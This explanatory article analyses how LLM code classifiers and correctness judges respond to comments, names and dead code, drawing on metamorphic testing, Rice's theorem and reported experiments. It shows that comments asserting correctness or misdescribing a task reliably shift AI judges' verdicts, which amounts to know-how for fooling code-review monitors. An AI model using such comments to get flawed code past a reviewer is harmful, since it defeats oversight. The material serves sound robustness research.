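# Judging what code does versus what it says: how language model classifiers respond to comments, names and dead code

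## Program behaviour, program text and the classifiers that read both

Large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text to generate text, now judge code as well as write it. Companies and researchers use them to decide whether a function has a security hole, a downloaded package is malicious, a solution is correct, or a command is safe to run. A model or prompt that does this job is a *safety classifier*. It takes in code, or an action that another system proposes, and returns a verdict.

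A classifier's verdict is meant to be about what the code does when it runs. But a source file also contains comments, variable names and functions that nothing calls any more, none of which affect what the code does. A compiler or interpreter ignores almost all of this material, but a language model processes it along with the rest of the file, and it can change the verdict.

### One function in five versions

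A short Python function is enough to show the problem. It looks up a person in a database by name.

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

This bare function is version one. It pastes the name into a command in SQL, the language used to give most databases instructions. If the name contains a single quotation mark, the mark ends the quoted text early, and the database treats whatever follows as part of the command. This flaw is called SQL injection. *CWE-89*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists what a hostile user can gain from it, including other people's data, the power to alter or delete records, and sometimes a login as somebody else. The flaw can also affect honest users. MITRE gives the surname O'Reilly as an example of a valid input that such a query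 cannot accept unaltered.

Version two adds a comment stating that the input has already been checked. Version three gives the local variable `query` another name. Version four adds a second function, which nothing calls. Version five repairs the flaw:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder. The database now receives the command and the name separately, so it treats the name as data whatever characters the name contains.

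Versions one to four behave the same way for every possible name. A classifier that flags version one should therefore also flag versions two, three and four, but not version five. The amount of changed text doesn't show whether the behaviour changed. The uncalled function in version four might double the length of the file, while the repair in version five changes only a few characters. Casual testing wouldn't help much either, because versions one and five return the same rows for Smith and Jones and differ only when a name contains a quotation mark.

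The comment in version two might be true, since some other part of the program might check every name before it reaches this function. The function itself would still be as open to injection as before. The system would be safe because of the checking code, and a reviewer who wants to rely on that code would have to read it.

### Behaviour, inert text and dead code

The *behaviour* of a program, which computer scientists call its semantics, consists of the outputs and effects it produces when run on every possible input. The definition includes effects because return values leave out much of what matters in security, such as whether a function that returns the right answer also deletes a database table.

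Two programs with the same behaviour are equivalent. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about pairs of Python programs, defines equivalence slightly more narrowly, as producing the same output for every input.

*Inert text* is text in a source file that someone can change or remove without changing the program's behaviour. It includes ordinary comments, local variable names and code that never runs.

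*Dead code* is code that never runs, or that runs and produces a result nothing uses. The second kind is inert only if it has no side effects. For example, a division whose result is never used will still crash the program when the divisor is zero. Dead code can also make a program look protected when it isn't. CVELogic's *CWE 561* page lists a vulnerability from May 2026 in Netatalk, a file server for Apple computers. The source code contained a bounds check, which tests whether incoming data fits the space set aside for it, but the program could never reach that check.

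A *behaviour-preserving change* is an edit after which the program does exactly what it did before. Such edits can change code that runs as well as inert text. Three of the five preserving edits that Saghatchian and colleagues use change only inert text, by renaming a variable, inserting an assignment that nothing uses, or inserting a block that never runs. The other two rewrite code that runs. One turns `a > b` into `b < a`, and the other replaces one kind of loop with another. Their four behaviour-altering edits change about as little text. For example, one swaps plus and minus signs, and another swaps "and" with "or".

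Anyone who automates such edits has to check that they work as intended. Saghatchian and colleagues required a program to pass its whole test suite after a preserving edit and to fail at least one test after an altering one. Eight programs had suites with no edge-case tests, so the researchers added one to each. This is a sensible check, but a test suite covers only a finite number of inputs. Versions one and five of the database function would appear equivalent under a suite that contained only plain surnames.

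### When a comment is not inert

Whether text is inert depends on the programming language. In Go, a language that Google developed, some comments are instructions. The Go Wiki's *Comments* page describes a whole family of them:

- A comment that begins `//go:build` decides whether the compiler includes a file at all, so that `//go:build linux` restricts a file to Linux.
- A `//go:embed` comment copies outside files into the finished program.
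- Comments placed directly above the line `import "C"` can hold declarations in C, another language, that the Go code then uses.

A tool that strips every comment from a Go project before review may therefore hand the reviewer a different program.

Python is stricter, but it also has exceptions. According to the Python documentation's *Lexical analysis* chapter, the syntax ignores comments, except that a comment in the first two lines of a file can declare the file's character encoding. Docstrings, the descriptive strings that programmers put at the top of a function, read like comments, but Python keeps them while the program runs. The Python documentation's *inspect* page describes functions that let a program fetch its own docstrings, variable names and source text, and even the comment lines just above a function. Some command-line tools build their whole interface from a docstring, so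 editing the docstring changes the program's behaviour.

Whether an edit changes a program's behaviour also depends on who or what is observing it. A new comment at the top of a file pushes every later line down by one, which changes the line numbers in error reports. A user who sees only results would notice no difference, but the change may matter to a script that parses error logs. Renaming a function's parameter breaks callers that pass it by name but not those that pass it by position, which is why version three renames only a local variable. By convention, experimenters usually choose edits that no ordinary user of the program could detect and leave out programs that inspect themselves.

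### How classifiers turn code into a verdict

*Vulnerability detectors* look for flaws that an attacker could use. Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, reviewed 227 studies of them from January 2020 to June 2025. In 156 of the studies, the model classifies code as vulnerable or not. In 90 it picks the type of weakness from several, and in 27 it checks whether one particular weakness is present. Some studies use more than one format, and a few systems chain them, with a yes-or-no model passing suspicious code to a more specialised one. The format affects what counts as a changed verdict. If a detector labels one version of a program as SQL injection and another version as a different weakness, a yes-or-no score would show no change.

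Language models are commonly used to classify code in two ways. In prompting, a tool sends the model a written request containing the code, and other software searches the model's reply for a verdict. The model may give its verdict at once (a *direct answer*) or write out its reasoning first (a *step-by-step answer*). Replies do not always fit the expected pattern, and Saghatchian and colleagues count as wrong any reply that their software cannot interpret. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples. The model then typically outputs a score for each program, and programs that score above a chosen threshold are flagged. A comment can therefore change the score without changing the verdict. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and a comment lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6, the program is still flagged.

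The model's input matters as much as how it answers. Many systems in the review give the model raw source code, including all comments and names. Others first convert the code into a graph of its structure or data flow, or extract the statements connected to a suspicious operation. Some of these conversions remove inert text. Saghatchian and colleagues, for example, parse each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and then print it back out as code, which deletes the comments but keeps the names. Versions one and two are identical after such a step, so a classifier cannot respond differently to them, though it can still respond to version three.

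*Malicious-package scanners* examine the bundles of code that developers download from public registries. They check whether a package does anything harmful to the people who install it, such as stealing their passwords. A package can contain hundreds of files, so a scanner usually has to select or summarise them before giving the model any input.

*Judges of correctness* receive a task description and a proposed solution, and return either a pass/fail verdict or a mark. They fit the definitions above awkwardly. If the docstring is the only statement of the task, it is inert when the program runs but still determines the correct verdict, because a function that sorts in ascending order is correct under one description and wrong under another. For such a judge, the description has to stay fixed while everything else varies.

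*Guard models* label another AI system's inputs or outputs, including code, as allowed or not under some policy. *Action checkers* screen the commands and scripts proposed by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands. Before a command or script runs, the checker allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Its behaviour depends on the environment it runs in as well as its text, since a command that deletes a folder can be routine in one directory and disastrous in another.

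### Invariance and sensitivity

Write $f(p)$ for the verdict that a classifier gives on program $p$, and $T$ for a behaviour-preserving change, so that $T(p)$ is the edited program. The classifier has *invariance* if

$$f(T(p)) = f(p)$$

for every program $p$ and every behaviour-preserving change $T$. The question, the task description and the surroundings stay the same on both sides.

Any classifier that is always right has this invariance. Suppose the correct verdict $y(p)$ depends only on behaviour. Since $p$ and $T(p)$ behave alike, $y(T(p)) = y(p)$, so a classifier with $f = y$ everywhere also satisfies $f(T(p)) = f(p)$. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can give the correct verdict for every program, but each failure of invariance is still an error that somebody can find and count.

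A classifier can be invariant without being accurate. One that flags every program is perfectly invariant, and so is one that flags nothing. The first has a *recall* (the share of bad programs it flags) of 100%, but its *false positive rate* (the share of good programs it flags) is also 100%. Real models can come close to this. One small model in the SCRBench tests answered "not equivalent" so often that it was right on 99% of the non-equivalent pairs and 12% of the equivalent ones.

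A classifier therefore needs *sensitivity* as well as invariance. It is sensitive if it gives different verdicts to programs whose behaviour differs in the respect being judged. For the database function, that means flagging versions one to four and clearing version five. Studies that test only the first four versions cannot distinguish a classifier that judges behaviour from one that gives the same verdict whatever the code does. A defence that makes a classifier's verdicts more consistent may also do so by making it less sensitive.

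### Metamorphic testing

Testers usually check software by comparing its output with the right answer, but often nobody knows the right answer. They call a source of right answers an oracle, and have long worried about how to test without one. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to do this. The tester takes a test that the program seems to have passed, changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the output, and runs the program again.

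One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. For a large network, it is very hard to check that a route really is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. A tester can swap the two points, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance. This test doesn't work in a network with one-way connections, so the tester has to understand the problem well enough to know which changes are safe. Changing comments in Go requires similar knowledge, because some comments affect how the program is built.

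Chen and colleagues also wanted to learn more from tests that succeed. They describe a search program with a faulty line that still finds the number 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. Searching for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, exposes the fault. Similarly, a classifier's correct verdict on version one of the database function does not show that it would judge the other four versions correctly.

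In later terminology, set out formally in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations (2022)*, the original input is the source test case and the altered one is the follow-up test case. The metamorphic relation is a property that must hold across the inputs and their outputs. For a safety classifier $f$, the source test case is a program $p$, the follow-up is $T(p)$, and the relation is $f(T(p)) = f(p)$. A *metamorphic test* of the classifier changes code in a way that should not alter the verdict and checks whether the verdict stays the same.

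The test is especially useful for classifiers of code because it needs no labels, and the labels in vulnerability datasets are often wrong. When a yes-or-no verdict changes between two programs that behave alike, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The classifier's average error rate over the two versions is therefore at least half the share of pairs whose verdicts differ. The test can reveal errors but can't show that a classifier is correct, since one that wrongly clears both versions of a program still passes.

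### Counting changed verdicts

The *flip rate* is the share of programs whose verdict changes after a behaviour-preserving edit. For example, a researcher might run a classifier on 200 vulnerable programs, first unchanged and then with a comment added to each.

| | Flagged with the comment | Not flagged with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged without it** | 138 | 12 |
| **Not flagged without it** | 6 | 44 |

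The classifier flagged 150 programs before the edit and 144 after it, so recall fell from 75% to 72%. But 18 verdicts changed, a flip rate of 9%. The classifier flagged 12 programs only before the edit and 6 only after it.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 for paired yes-or-no data, is a standard way to check whether a change of this kind could be due to chance. It leaves out the 182 programs whose verdict stayed the same and compares the split among the remaining 18 with the results of coin tosses. The chance of 6 or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 31,180 out of 262,144, or about 0.119. Doubling it, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.24. The drop in recall is therefore not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and a paper that reported only this test might conclude that comments make no difference.

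That conclusion would be wrong, because McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction. Had the flips split 9 and 9, recall would not have changed and the *p*-value would be 1, but the flip rate would still be 9%. A test of average accuracy can therefore miss real instability. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, no significance test is needed to show that comments changed 18 verdicts they should not have affected. The direction of the flips also matters, because 12 vulnerable programs now go undetected, and the 6 new detections do not make those programs safe.

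Many classifiers can give different verdicts on the same code, though, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. If a model flags a given program with probability $q$, two independent runs on it disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. With $q = 0.95$ for every program, verdicts would flip on an average of 9.5% of unchanged programs, about as many as the comment flipped in the example.

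The remedy is to run the classifier repeatedly on the unchanged programs and measure how often its answer changes. A 9% flip rate is meaningful if this background rate is 1%, but means very little if it is 8%. Some researchers reduce the randomness instead. Saghatchian and colleagues collect one response per pair at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. This removes most of the variation, but one run isn't enough to measure what remains.

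Voting also makes verdicts more consistent. Kaniewski and colleagues describe systems that run the same prompt three times and flag a file if at least two of the runs do. If each run independently flags the file with probability $q = 0.95$, two such votes disagree only about 1.4% of the time. But voting does not remove a real effect of the text. If a comment lowers $q$ from 0.95 to 0.3, the chance that the vote flags the program falls from about 99% to 22%.

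## What theory says about judging behaviour from text

When a classifier changes its verdict after an edit, the change counts as an error only if the edit did not alter the program's behaviour. For some kinds of edit, computer scientists can prove that the behaviour is unchanged because they can define exactly what a program does.

### Running a program by rules

An *operational semantics* defines a programming language through rules for running its programs one small step at a time. Plotkin's *A Structural Approach to Operational Semantics* (1981) gave the method the form that became standard. At each moment of a run, the *configuration* consists of the part of the program still to run and the *store*, a record of every variable's current value. *Transition rules* determine which configuration can come next, and the run ends when no program is left.

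Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, illustrate such rules with a tiny language of assignments and sums. If `price` is 3, the statement `total = price + 2` runs in three steps:

| Program still to run | Store | Rule that leads to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| `total = price + 2` | price is 3 | replace a variable with its value |
| `total = 3 + 2` | price is 3 | replace a sum of two numbers with the answer |
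| `total = 5` | price is 3 | record the value and delete the assignment |
| nothing | price is 3, total is 5 | |

A comment after the statement would not change this table. Plotkin's rules apply to a program's grammatical structure and never to its raw text. A parser has to build that structure first, and it normally throws comments away in the process. No configuration then contains a comment, so no rule can respond to one. (Go's build comments take effect earlier, when the build tool chooses which files to compile.)

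Names do appear in configurations, so renaming takes a little more argument. If `price` becomes `a` and `total` becomes `b` throughout the table, in the store as well as the program, every row still follows from the one above by the same rule. *PEQcheck* (2021), a technical report on checking code equivalence, proves by induction on the number of steps that whenever the original program can take a step, the renamed program can take the matching one. The renamed run ends with 5 stored under `b` instead of `total`. This makes no difference as long as nothing outside the program looks up `total`, so only local names count as inert.

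The renaming also has to keep different variables distinct. *Capture-Avoiding and Hygienic Program Transformations (incl. Proofs)* (2014) requires two renamed programs to have the same binding structure, meaning that each use of a name still refers to the same declaration. Suppose somebody renames `query` to `name` in version five, the repaired database function, where `name` is already a parameter. The SQL command then overwrites the person's name, and the function searches for a user called "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?". The same renaming happens to do no damage in version one, because that version no longer needs the person's name when it overwrites it.

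Plotkin counts two expressions as equivalent if they give the same result for every possible store, however many steps they take. But he also warns in the notes that choosing the right definition of external behaviour is a matter of experience. A password check that takes longer when a guess is nearly right may be equivalent to a safe one under Plotkin's definition, even though an attacker could tell them apart by timing them.

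### Rice's theorem

Equivalence is easy to define, but no algorithm can check it for all programs. This follows from a theorem that Rice (1953) summed up in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". In modern terms, if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can finish and correctly report, for every program, whether it has that property. According to *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), the properties this covers include memory safety, whether a given part of a program is unreachable, and whether two programs are equivalent.

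Rice's theorem, usually cited as a limit on accuracy, also limits invariance, even for a classifier that isn't meant to be accurate. Suppose a classifier is an algorithm that always returns a verdict and gives the same verdict to any two programs that behave alike. Whether it flags a program then depends only on the program's behaviour, and the classifier decides which programs are in the flagged group. By Rice's theorem, that group must contain either every program or none. The same reasoning applies to each label if there are more than two, so the classifier gives every program the same verdict.

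The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will finish. Suppose an invariant classifier clears a program that loops forever and does nothing else, but flags some other program $b$. (If it flags the looping program instead, the same argument works with "clears" and "flags" swapped.) For any program $a$ and input $i$, we can build a program $t$ that first runs $a$ on $i$ in isolation, discarding the output, and then does whatever $b$ does.

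- If $a$ finishes on $i$, then $t$ behaves exactly like $b$, so the classifier flags it.
- If $a$ never finishes on $i$, then $t$ behaves like the endless loop, so the classifier clears it.

The verdict on $t$ would reveal whether $a$ finishes on $i$, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in general. So if the invariant classifier flags any program, it must also flag an endless loop.

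The argument applies to language models because a limit on the length of the reply makes them algorithms that always stop. It still applies when a model picks words at random, because an algorithm can compute the probability that the model flags a program, and the same argument covers that probability.

Any classifier that flags some programs and clears others must therefore give different verdicts on at least one pair of equivalent programs. The theorem does not identify the pair or imply that such pairs are common in the code people write. It also assumes no limit on program length, while a real model can accept only a limited amount of text. For programs up to any fixed length, a correct table of verdicts exists, but no single algorithm can produce that table for every length.

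A problem that is undecidable in general can still be manageable in practice. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tested language models on termination problems from SV-COMP, a competition for program-verification tools. It found that the best reasoning models were nearly as accurate as specialised tools at predicting whether programs would stop. The models were much weaker at constructing valid proofs, and did worse on longer code.

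Static analysers, which examine code without running it, show how invariance can fail. An analyser might record only the range of each variable. If `i` lies between 0 and 9, it calculates that `i - i` lies between −9 and 9, because it doesn't record that both numbers are the same. It will warn that `items[i - i]` might read outside a ten-item list, but it won't warn about `items[0]`, although the two always read the same item. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) studies abstract interpretation, the theory behind such tools. An analysis of this kind is sound, so what it verifies is true, but it gives false alarms wherever it loses precision, and its quality "strictly depends upon the way the code is written". The paper proves that no algorithm can list exactly those programs on which a given non-trivial analysis loses no precision.

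This analyser still gives the same answer when only the comments change. Its inconsistency comes from how it approximates the code that runs. Rice's theorem makes some inconsistency unavoidable, but it does not explain why a verdict would change when only a comment does.

### Edits that a classifier can provably ignore

Exact invariance is possible for any kind of edit that an algorithm can undo. Let $N$ be a procedure that rewrites each program in a standard form, chosen so that the edit $T$ makes no difference to the result. A classifier $g$ that applies $f$ only to the standard form is then invariant under $T$:

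$$g(p) = f(N(p)) \quad\text{and}\quad N(T(p)) = N(p) \quad\text{together give}\quad g(T(p)) = g(p)$$

This holds even if $f$ is a language model that reacts strongly to comments, because the model never receives the text that varies.

In most languages, the parse-and-reprint step that Saghatchian and colleagues use is enough to handle comments. For local names, $N$ can number the variables in order of appearance. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) places sameness up to renaming on a scale from identical structure and names, which is trivial to check, to identical behaviour, which is undecidable. In Python notation, `lambda x: x + y` and `lambda p: p + y` are the same function up to renaming, but `lambda q: q + z` is different because `y` and `z` are defined elsewhere and may have different values. *Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) uses the same idea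 to save work, since a compiler tester needs to keep only one of the test programs that differ only by consistent renaming.

Unreachable code is harder, since no algorithm can find all of it, but $N$ can delete whatever its check proves unreachable. A simple check can prove that a statement directly after a `return` will never run, while a block that runs only if `n * n < 0` needs a check that handles some arithmetic. Deleting unreachable code can also change what a program does. In Python, an assignment that never runs can still make a global name local to a function, which then crashes when it reads the name. Deleting the assignment would stop the crash, so $N$ has to leave it in or record its effect. $N$ should also delete dead code before numbering the variables, or a variable that appears only in a dead block would shift all the later numbers.

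Full invariance is possible when programs are bounded. If a function has finitely many possible inputs and always stops within a known number of steps, an algorithm can run it on every input and use the table of results as the standard form. A fixed amount of memory also helps, because a deterministic program with $n$ bits of memory and no further input has at most $2^n$ states. If it runs for more than $2^n$ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. These methods can be very slow. A function of two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Automatic solvers are often much faster because they reason about many inputs at once.

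### When a comment is evidence

A classifier can ignore comments, but a reader trying to reach the best verdict may have reason to use them. *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) describes code as having two channels. One specifies what the machine executes, and the other, made up of names and comments, explains the code to people. Programmers rely on the second because working through the first is tiring. Reading the name `quicksort`, if the name is correct, is much easier than stepping through the sorting algorithm.

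Suppose a function's behaviour alone determines whether it is vulnerable. A reviewer who has analysed that behaviour completely already knows the answer, so a comment adds nothing. If the analysis is incomplete, a comment can still carry information about what the reviewer has not worked out.

For example, suppose 10% of functions are vulnerable, and a reassuring comment appears on 5% of the vulnerable functions and 20% of the safe ones. Perhaps careful programmers are more likely both to check their inputs and to write about it. Among 1,000 functions, 5 vulnerable ones and 180 safe ones have the comment. By Bayes' rule,

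$$P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{comment}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.20 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.005}{0.185} \approx 2.7\%$$

A reviewer who knows nothing else about a function is right to lower the estimated risk from 10% to 2.7% if the comment is present, and to raise it to about 11.7% if it is absent.

The comment divides the odds by four. If the code itself suggests an 80% chance of a vulnerability, or odds of 4 to 1, the comment brings the odds down to 1 to 1, or 50%. (This assumes that, among vulnerable functions and among safe ones, the comment is unrelated to the other evidence.) If the reviewer has a *witness* (an input and an observed result that demonstrate the flaw), the probability is already 100% and the comment cannot lower it. A good analysis of the code leaves most estimates close to 0% or 100%, where a comment rarely changes the verdict. Frequent flips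 suggest that the analysis left many verdicts uncertain.

The calculation also depends on how the comment got there. In an experiment, a researcher adds it to safe and unsafe functions alike, so it is no longer evidence of whether they are safe. A classifier that learned the 5% and 20% figures from ordinary code would still lower its estimates. Its flip rate in the experiment measures how heavily it relies on the correlation, but not how often that reliance causes errors in code whose authors were honest.

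Authors who want their code to pass review can deliberately break the correlation. If $a$ is the share of vulnerable functions that have the comment and the other figures stay the same, the risk for a function with the comment is $a/(a + 1.8)$.

| Vulnerable functions with the comment | Actual risk when the comment is present |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 21.7% |
| 100% | 35.7% |

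When 20% of vulnerable functions have the comment, it is no evidence either way, and above that it should make a reviewer more suspicious. A reviewer who tracks outcomes could notice the change. A model trained on older code would still estimate the risk at 2.7%, an eighth of the true figure once half the vulnerable functions have the comment. Comments take almost no effort to write, so lowering the risk estimate by a fixed amount whenever one appears encourages people to write more of them.

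Casalnuovo and colleagues recognise this limit. They suggest using names and comments to decide where to focus limited testing time, but only "in a non-adversarial setting". They also propose looking for places where the two channels conflict. For instance, an analyser could warn when a pointer whose name includes "unique" might refer to more than one object. They cite AsDroid, which finds malicious behaviour in Android apps by looking for mismatches between the text on an app's screens and what its code does, such as sending text messages.

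Checking a program's text against its behaviour is safer than believing the text, because a false statement then counts as evidence against the program. The program's author can still manipulate this check by avoiding any statement that a tool could test, or by writing text that draws limited testing time towards harmless functions.

### Specification and intent

On a strict view, any response to inert text is an error, because the correct label depends only on behaviour. The Bayes example shows that a comment can improve a guess on average, but this doesn't refute the strict view, because the reviewer has the code and could analyse it instead of guessing.

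The opposing view is that the label often depends on more than behaviour. *Natural language is a programming language* (Ernst, 2017) calls treating software as source code alone a "powerful, but limited" approach, because developers also work with tests, documentation and variable names. A program that erases a disk is useful to someone selling a laptop, but it is sabotage if it was presented as a screensaver. The instructions could be identical in both cases, but the program's author led the user to expect different things. Without some account of what the user was led to expect, "malicious" may have no definite meaning.

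Both views are compatible with the idea that a verdict depends on the program's behaviour and on a specification of what the program is supposed to do, and that the verdict should change only if one of these changes. They differ on whether text inside the file may supply the specification.

A comment can state a requirement or make a claim of fact. A comment on the database function might require callers to check every name first, which could move the blame for an injection from the function to a caller that skips the check. The comment in version two makes a claim of fact about other code, which the reviewer can verify.

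A dishonest author can write requirements as easily as false claims, and a convenient requirement could excuse almost any flaw. The specification for untrusted code therefore has to come from someone other than the author, or from text that users rely on, such as the app screens that AsDroid examines. Narrow questions need less specification. Whether a hostile name can alter an SQL command doesn't depend on what the programmer intended, so the strict view is largely right for SQL injection once the reviewer knows which inputs an attacker controls. Judging whether code is malicious still requires a statement of its purpose.

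### When the words are the harm

Some verdicts are about the text of the code itself. For example, Linux kernel developers renamed a helper function called `d_genocide()` in version 6.19 because the name broke their guidelines on inclusive language. The renaming was not meant to change what the kernel did, but a classifier that checks code for offensive language should give different verdicts before and after it.

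In *Think Before You Code*, Tan, Wang and Tan (2026) studied this kind of harm in code that models write. They took two standard sets of Python tasks and added an instruction to rename a function's first parameter to an extremely offensive word. They used five such words, which produced 820 requests from one set and 2,135 from the other, and gave the requests to six models. The tests supply arguments by position, so the parameter's name doesn't affect whether the code passes.

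On the smaller set, GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest of the six, wrote code that passed the tests 94.6% of the time. Only 20.6% of its responses both passed and left out the offensive word, so about 74% were working code that contained it. Scoring behaviour alone would have missed nearly all of this. Asking the model to think step by step left the share of responses that passed without the word almost unchanged at 20.5%, while a short safety reminder raised it to 43%. Tan and colleagues then had the model check the request for harmful language and review the programming task separately before writing code. With this method, 89.5% of responses passed and left out the word.

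Weaker models gained less. CodeLlama went from 1.5% to 28.5% on the same set, while CodeGemma mostly replied without any code. The measure checks only whether one of five known words appears in the code, so it would miss a different insult.

The experiment tested models that write code, but it also bears directly on classifiers that judge code. If renaming a variable changes a classifier's verdict, the change is a mistake when the question is whether the code is vulnerable, but it may be correct when the question is whether the wording is abusive. Some guard models apply a policy that covers both questions and return a single label, "unsafe". A flip rate for these models is hard to interpret unless the tester knows which part of the policy produced each verdict.

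## Experiments that change the comments

If a classifier has fully analysed a program, an added comment should not change its verdict. In one large experiment, models that judged whether contest programs were correct changed many of their verdicts when researchers added comments. In another, models that looked for security flaws kept almost the same average score after comments were added.

### Six changes to contest programs

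Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested language models that judge whether code is correct. They took programs from CodeNet, a public collection of programming contest submissions. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 beginner-level problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, or 2,000 programs in total. The incorrect solutions all ran but gave wrong answers, so a judge couldn't reject them just for failing to compile.

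The researchers deleted the existing comments and then made six changes, one at a time:

- a comment declaring the code correct
- a comment crediting an expert author
- a comment crediting a beginner
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random 24-letter names for the variables
- an extra function that nothing calls

Six models judged the programs. Each received the task description and one program, wrote out its reasoning, and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The task description stayed the same and was separate from the code, so nothing in the code could change what counted as a correct solution. None of the six changes should have changed any verdict.

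They did not. These are the shares of Java programs that two of the judges accepted as correct:

| Change | GPT-4o: correct programs | GPT-4o: incorrect programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 36.7% | 61.7% | 15.2% |
| Declared correct | 91.8% | 49.0% | 79.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert author | 87.0% | 41.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% |
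| Beginner author | 80.1% | 32.7% | 52.2% | 11.5% |
| Task misdescribed | 59.8% | 21.5% | 43.2% | 13.7% |
| Random names | 84.8% | 44.2% | 70.8% | 25.0% |
| Uncalled function | 81.5% | 41.2% | 65.3% | 21.5% |

When comments misdescribed the task, GPT-4o lost 26.7 points on correct Java programs, its largest drop in any language. Some models lost more, such as Llama 3.1 70B, which dropped 31.3 points on correct Go programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more than double the share of incorrect Java programs when a comment said the code was correct.

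The judges' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In one example, a judge repeated the false description of the task and used it to justify rejecting a correct program. In others, where a comment declared the code correct or credited an expert, the judge reasoned soundly about an incorrect program but accepted it anyway. Someone reading the reasoning would catch the second kind of error more easily, because the verdict contradicts the reasoning.

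### Positive and negative bias

Moon and colleagues call a change a positive bias if it makes a judge more likely to answer "correct", whether or not the program is correct, and a negative bias if it makes that answer less likely. A positive bias raises accuracy on correct programs and lowers it on incorrect ones, so the researchers report accuracy separately for each group.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias. With a comment declaring the code correct, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83.3% of correct Python programs, up from 49.0%, but also 41.9% of incorrect ones, up from 16.5%. The model had been too strict, and the comment made it more lenient, which raised its average accuracy over the two groups from 66.3% to 70.7%. Anyone who looked only at that average would conclude that the comment had helped, even though the model now accepted two and a half times as many incorrect programs.

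Comments declaring the code correct biased every model in the code's favor, in every language. The average absolute change in accuracy was 8.7 points for GPT-4o, 16.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. Across all the judges, comments that misdescribed the task changed accuracy by 15.3 points and nearly always made the judges stricter. Comments crediting the code to a beginner also made them stricter, with a smaller change of 5.6 points. Comments crediting an expert had weak and inconsistent effects.

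Moon and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably more robust. Misdescribing the task moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's by only 11.7. But GPT-4o was the more robust of the two if we measure the share of correct acceptances each model lost. Llama had little room to fall, since it accepted just 12% of correct Python programs before the change. That rate fell to 2%, a loss of five-sixths, while GPT-4o's fell from 84.7% to 60.5%, a loss of less than a third.

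These figures are also net changes, so the flip rates may be higher.

### Longer names and more uncalled functions

Random variable names tended to make judges more lenient, which is surprising because people usually find such code harder to follow. Moon and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs with random names of different lengths. One-letter names made it stricter, but longer names made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length. At 24 letters, it accepted 84.3% of correct programs, up from 79.7%, and 48.2% of incorrect ones, up from 36.5%.

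Lost meaning can't fully explain this, because random names of one letter and 24 letters are equally uninformative, yet they moved verdicts in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication, but they did not test this. In their own example, the judge's reasoning about a renamed program was wrong. An explanation that fits this example at least as well is that the judge failed to follow the logic, missed the bug and accepted the program by default.

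Adding a single uncalled function changed accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, in no consistent direction. Adding more had a clearer effect. With eight uncalled functions in each Python program, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 89.3% of correct programs and 53.4% of incorrect ones. These programs were five to six times as long as the originals, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity. The source of the extra functions may also matter, because they came from correct solutions to other problems, so most of the text in each file was good code even when the part that ran was wrong.

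### Asking for test cases first

One possible remedy is to have the judge check the program against test cases instead of assessing it directly. Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases from the task description alone. The model then received the code and those test cases, and judged whether the program would pass by predicting each result from the code, without running the tests.

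This helped against comments that misdescribed the task, reducing their effect from 10.8 points to 3.3 on correct Python programs and from 13.0 to 3.4 on incorrect ones. It helped much less against a comment declaring the code correct. That comment still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, down from 8.4, and of incorrect programs by 6.7 points, down from 11.7.

The pattern makes sense given the method. Test cases written from the description restate the task concretely, which makes a false account of the task easier to reject. But they add no independent evidence about what the code does, because the same model that reads the comment also predicts the program's output. Running the tests would supply that evidence, and an ordinary comment can't affect the result.

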